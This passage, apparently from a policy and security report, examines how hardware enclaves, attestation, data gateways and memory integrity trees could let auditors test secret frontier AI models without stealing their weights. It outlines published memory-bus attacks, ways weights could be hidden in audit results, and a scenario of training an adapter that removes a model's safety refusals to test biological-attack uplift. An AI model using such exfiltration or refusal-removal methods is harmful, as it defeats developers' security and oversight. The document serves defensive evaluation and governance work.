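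Seals, cameras and switches are ordinary products that cost little compared with an AI server. More advanced protection is still at the research stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes work on detecting tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. It also says that confidential computing needs enclosures that can prevent, or at least record, physical attacks.

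An inspector might miss a memory module that someone modified before delivery. Buying modules from ordinary stock and choosing among them at random would make it harder to plant one. Seals are also weak protection against a government that owns the building, because it can replace the guards and take as long as it likes to study the alarm.

### Patching quickly and trusting briefly

New flaws keep appearing in current chips. On 11 August, Intel (2026) released TDX firmware to fix flaws it rated high-severity. The same day, Intel fixed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that an attacker could exploit from the server's most privileged firmware. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that customers can use attestation to check whether a server has such updates.

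A developer could set its own minimum versions and sign a new approval for each server every day. The enclave would erase the weights if the approval didn't arrive. If researchers published an attack, the developer would stop renewing approvals, and the audit would pause until a fix arrived. Repeating the attestation adds little overhead, though a pause could lose some training progress.

Approving an enclave for only a short time before it must be checked again gives attackers less time to use a newly published flaw. It doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows, and it doesn't help once the weights have been copied.

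### Controlling what leaves

A limit on outgoing data works best outside the enclave, where it still holds if someone breaks into the enclave. The developer or a third party could put a small gateway on the server's only network cable and have it block outgoing data after, say, 100 megabytes a day. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that separate devices like this are easier to build and check than new features in AI chips. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, and perhaps several months of focused work would be enough to deploy them. But a gateway won't stop an auditor who controls the room from copying data by another route.

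A gateway can measure the amount of encrypted data but can't read it. If the results are secret from the developer, as the Gemini responses were, someone else has to check them for stolen weights. The developer and auditor could appoint a reviewer they both trust, or agree on checks that software runs inside the enclave before encrypting the results.

Those checks can remove many places to hide stolen data. A score rounded to a whole percentage has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. Twenty such scores could carry at most 133 bits, too few for a 256-bit key. For exported activations, the software could replace the last few bits of each number with random bits. The auditor would lose some precision, and a determined thief could still hide data in the remaining bits.

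Hardware that tracks sensitive data could also help. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband et al., 2026) describes an experimental processor that marks this data and follows it through every calculation. If marked data is about to leave the enclave by a route the programmer hasn't approved, the processor sends zeros instead. The tracking increased the circuit area by 10.8% and slowed programs by 5.69%.

KingsGuard addresses exploitable bugs in enclave code. It wouldn't catch an auditor who hid weights in a result that was supposed to leave the enclave. It also doesn't cover physical attacks, and it needs additional defences against timing attacks.

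### Memory that notices old data

TEE.fail worked because identical data produced identical ciphertext, and DDRop worked because the processor couldn't detect old data. Fixing either problem requires changing the memory hardware.

A hash tree would solve the problem of discarded writes. The processor calculates a short hash of every 64-byte line of memory. It then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it keeps on the chip. When it reads a line, it recalculates the hashes that depend on it. If a device on the memory bus has discarded the latest write, the old line produces a final hash that doesn't match the one on the chip, and the processor stops.

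SGX's original tree solved both problems by using write counters instead of plain hashes and including those counters in the encryption. The tree had to protect the counters because an attacker who restored an old one could make the ciphertext repeat.

The cost depends on how many items each group contains. With N lines of memory and groups of k, the number of levels is

log<sub>k</sub> N

rounded up. A terabyte has about 17 billion lines. With groups of eight, the tree has 12 levels and takes up about 14% as much memory as the data it protects. In the worst case, a single read requires 12 more, although the processor can keep the upper levels in its cache.

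With groups of 64, the tree has only six levels and takes up about 1.6% of memory. But 64 counters have to fit in one 64-byte line, which leaves at most eight bits for each. A counter that small runs out after 256 writes, and the processor then has to re-encrypt the whole group, which would slow down programs that write to the same memory repeatedly.

A manufacturer might start with an integrity tree that covers only page tables and the enclave's control records. The page tables for a terabyte of memory take up roughly two gigabytes. The tree would stop both of DDRop's published attacks on TDX, but attackers could still replay an enclave's ordinary data, and TEE.fail would still work.

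Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server processor that restores freshness to all enclave memory. Chuang and colleagues say that combining freshness with large memories needs more research. Servers already in use would stay vulnerable even if such a processor were released.

### Joining the processor and GPU reports

| Need | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, non-repeating memory encryption | No announcement apparent | No announcement apparent | Data-centre GPUs instead keep memory inside the package |
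| A protected link between processor and GPU | TDX Connect | Its own version of trusted I/O | Working with both companies |
| GPU report that names the virtual machine | Not applicable | Not applicable | No announcement apparent |
| Signed statement of who owns the server | Draft format | No equivalent announced | Not applicable |

TDX Connect is Intel's version of trusted I/O, the planned replacement for the readable buffer between a virtual machine and its GPU. Intel (2026) lists it among its confidential-computing features. TDX Connect has already had flaws, which Intel (2025) rated low severity and issued guidance for.

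A protected link lets the virtual machine check which GPU it is using. But the developer still learns which GPU it is from software in the virtual machine, so an attacker who forges the processor's report can also lie about the GPU. If Nvidia's GPUs named the attached virtual machine in their signed reports, the developer could compare those reports with the processor's. Even then, a GPU might accept an impostor that had a stolen processor key. Until Nvidia changes its reports, listing the individual GPUs and processors is the best substitute.

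Relays of the encrypted connection are easier to fix, because attesting after the connection is set up needs only new software. Rezabek and colleagues say that network delays make measurements of a server's reply time too inaccurate to detect a relay.

Some researchers would replace today's enclaves with hardware designed for verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would show each side only an evaluation's final result and prove that the test ran on the right model. Harack and colleagues warn that adding new mechanisms to AI chips would take several years.

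### What machine-checked proofs can repair

Many attacks on enclaves exploited mistakes in firmware. A machine-checked proof, in which a computer checks every step, can show that a program never makes a certain kind of mistake. Such proofs used to take too long for most software. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Proofs that take less work to produce could change that. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how they could help eliminate flaws in software and hardware. According to the workshop's summary, participants saw recent advances in formal methods, the field that produces such proofs, as one reason more trustworthy AI infrastructure is becoming feasible.

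Enclave firmware is an obvious candidate for formal verification, but it is hard to verify. A proof might show, for example, that a single-threaded program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. But the worst flaw Google found in TDX's migration code let a host interrupt the code after it had checked the debug setting and then change the setting. A proof that assumes the program runs without interruption would not rule out this flaw, so the proof has to allow for a hostile host that can act at any moment.

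Trask and colleagues note that processor microcode and the security processor's firmware are closed-source. Only Intel and AMD could prove anything about these programs or give someone else the code to do so. Customers could reasonably ask the two companies to start with the code that sets up memory protection and handles debugging.

Proofs about software can't fix flaws in memory hardware, because they assume that the hardware works as described. A proof of the TDX module would assume that memory returns the last value written to it. The module could correctly fill a new page table with empty entries while DDRop discarded the write. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about memory would be false. TEE.fail likewise needed no mistake in Intel's signing program, since the key leaked through the encrypted traffic.

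Programmers could instead assume that memory may return old data and prove their software safe anyway. The software would then have to detect old data itself, for example by maintaining a hash tree and keeping the root hash inside the processor. That might be practical for a few keys but would be far too slow for a terabyte of weights.

### One fine-tuning audit in three buildings

Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a secret trillion-parameter model would help with a biological attack if somebody removed its safety training. The auditor will spend 20 working days reading the model's activations and training an adapter that undoes its refusals.

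Some safeguards are necessary wherever the server is. Both sides must approve the code, the enclave must not allow remote login, and a gateway must limit outgoing data. The GPUs must have their memory inside the package and encrypt the links between them. When the audit ends, the enclave must destroy the adapter and reset the GPUs.

| Placement | Minimum extra safeguards | What could still go wrong |
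|---|---|---|
| Developer's building | For the weights, none; for the tests, an outside operator for the host and a rack the auditor can seal and film | Approved results hide stolen data; the developer breaks the enclave and reads the tests |
| Cloud that already holds the model or soon will | Listed chips, a whole server, current firmware, attestation after the connection is set up, a log of everyone who touches the rack | An insider installs an interposer; a government orders access; someone uses an unpublished software attack |
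| Auditor's or government's building | All the cloud safeguards, an outside operator for the host, a sealed and filmed rack, guards the auditor doesn't employ | Someone bribes a guard or modifies the memory before delivery; a state takes over the building |

When the enclave is in the developer's building, its security is already a poor reason to refuse auditors access. The one real danger is that weights could leave hidden in test results. The developer can rehearse this by hiding fake weights in the results of a test on the mock model and seeing whether the reviewers and the gateway stop them. If they do, the developer has no reasonable objection left on enclave grounds. Even so, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations of frontier AI have not given evaluators access to developers' live internal systems.

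In the cloud, refusing stops being reasonable when the developer can confirm the following:

- The attestation reports come from the listed processor and GPUs.
- The firmware fixes every published attack that works from software alone.
- Migration and debugging are off, and on Intel servers cryptographic integrity is on.
- The cloud company shares its record of who has opened the rack.
- The reviewers and gateway have passed the same rehearsal.

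An Intel TDX server could meet these conditions now if the cloud company cooperates and the enclave's software follows Intel's advice on side channels. An AMD server can't until it gets the complete fix for Mior. An insider could still use DDRop on either, but the same insider may already be able to attack the servers that run the model for customers.

According to the AViD summary, confidential computing is not yet suitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to clusters of many servers. Until such a system exists, a developer might reasonably say that a cloud enclave can't run the audit, but that is a practical objection rather than a security one.

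Even with the extra safeguards, the developer can still reasonably refuse to send this model to the auditor's premises. Nobody has tested all of them together against a determined owner of the hardware, and the model would be valuable enough for a state to try to steal it. Two developments would change this conclusion.

Better hardware is one safeguard that would change the answer. Intel or AMD would have to sell a server processor with fresh, non-repeating memory encryption and promise in writing that it withstands attacks on the memory bus. Independent laboratories would then have to try to break it and fail. A security certificate would also be useful evidence, but ANSSI reported in 2025 that Common Criteria, the main international certification scheme, had no standard for enclaves that run code remotely.

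The other safeguard is to keep the server in a building the auditor doesn't control. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and secure together, so that neither could read the data inside. A smaller version for audits could be a locked room run by a company that both the developer and the auditor accept. If both sides had inspected the hardware, could watch the cameras and had seen outside experts fail to get in, the developer could no longer reasonably refuse access on the grounds that an auditor left alone with the server could attack it.
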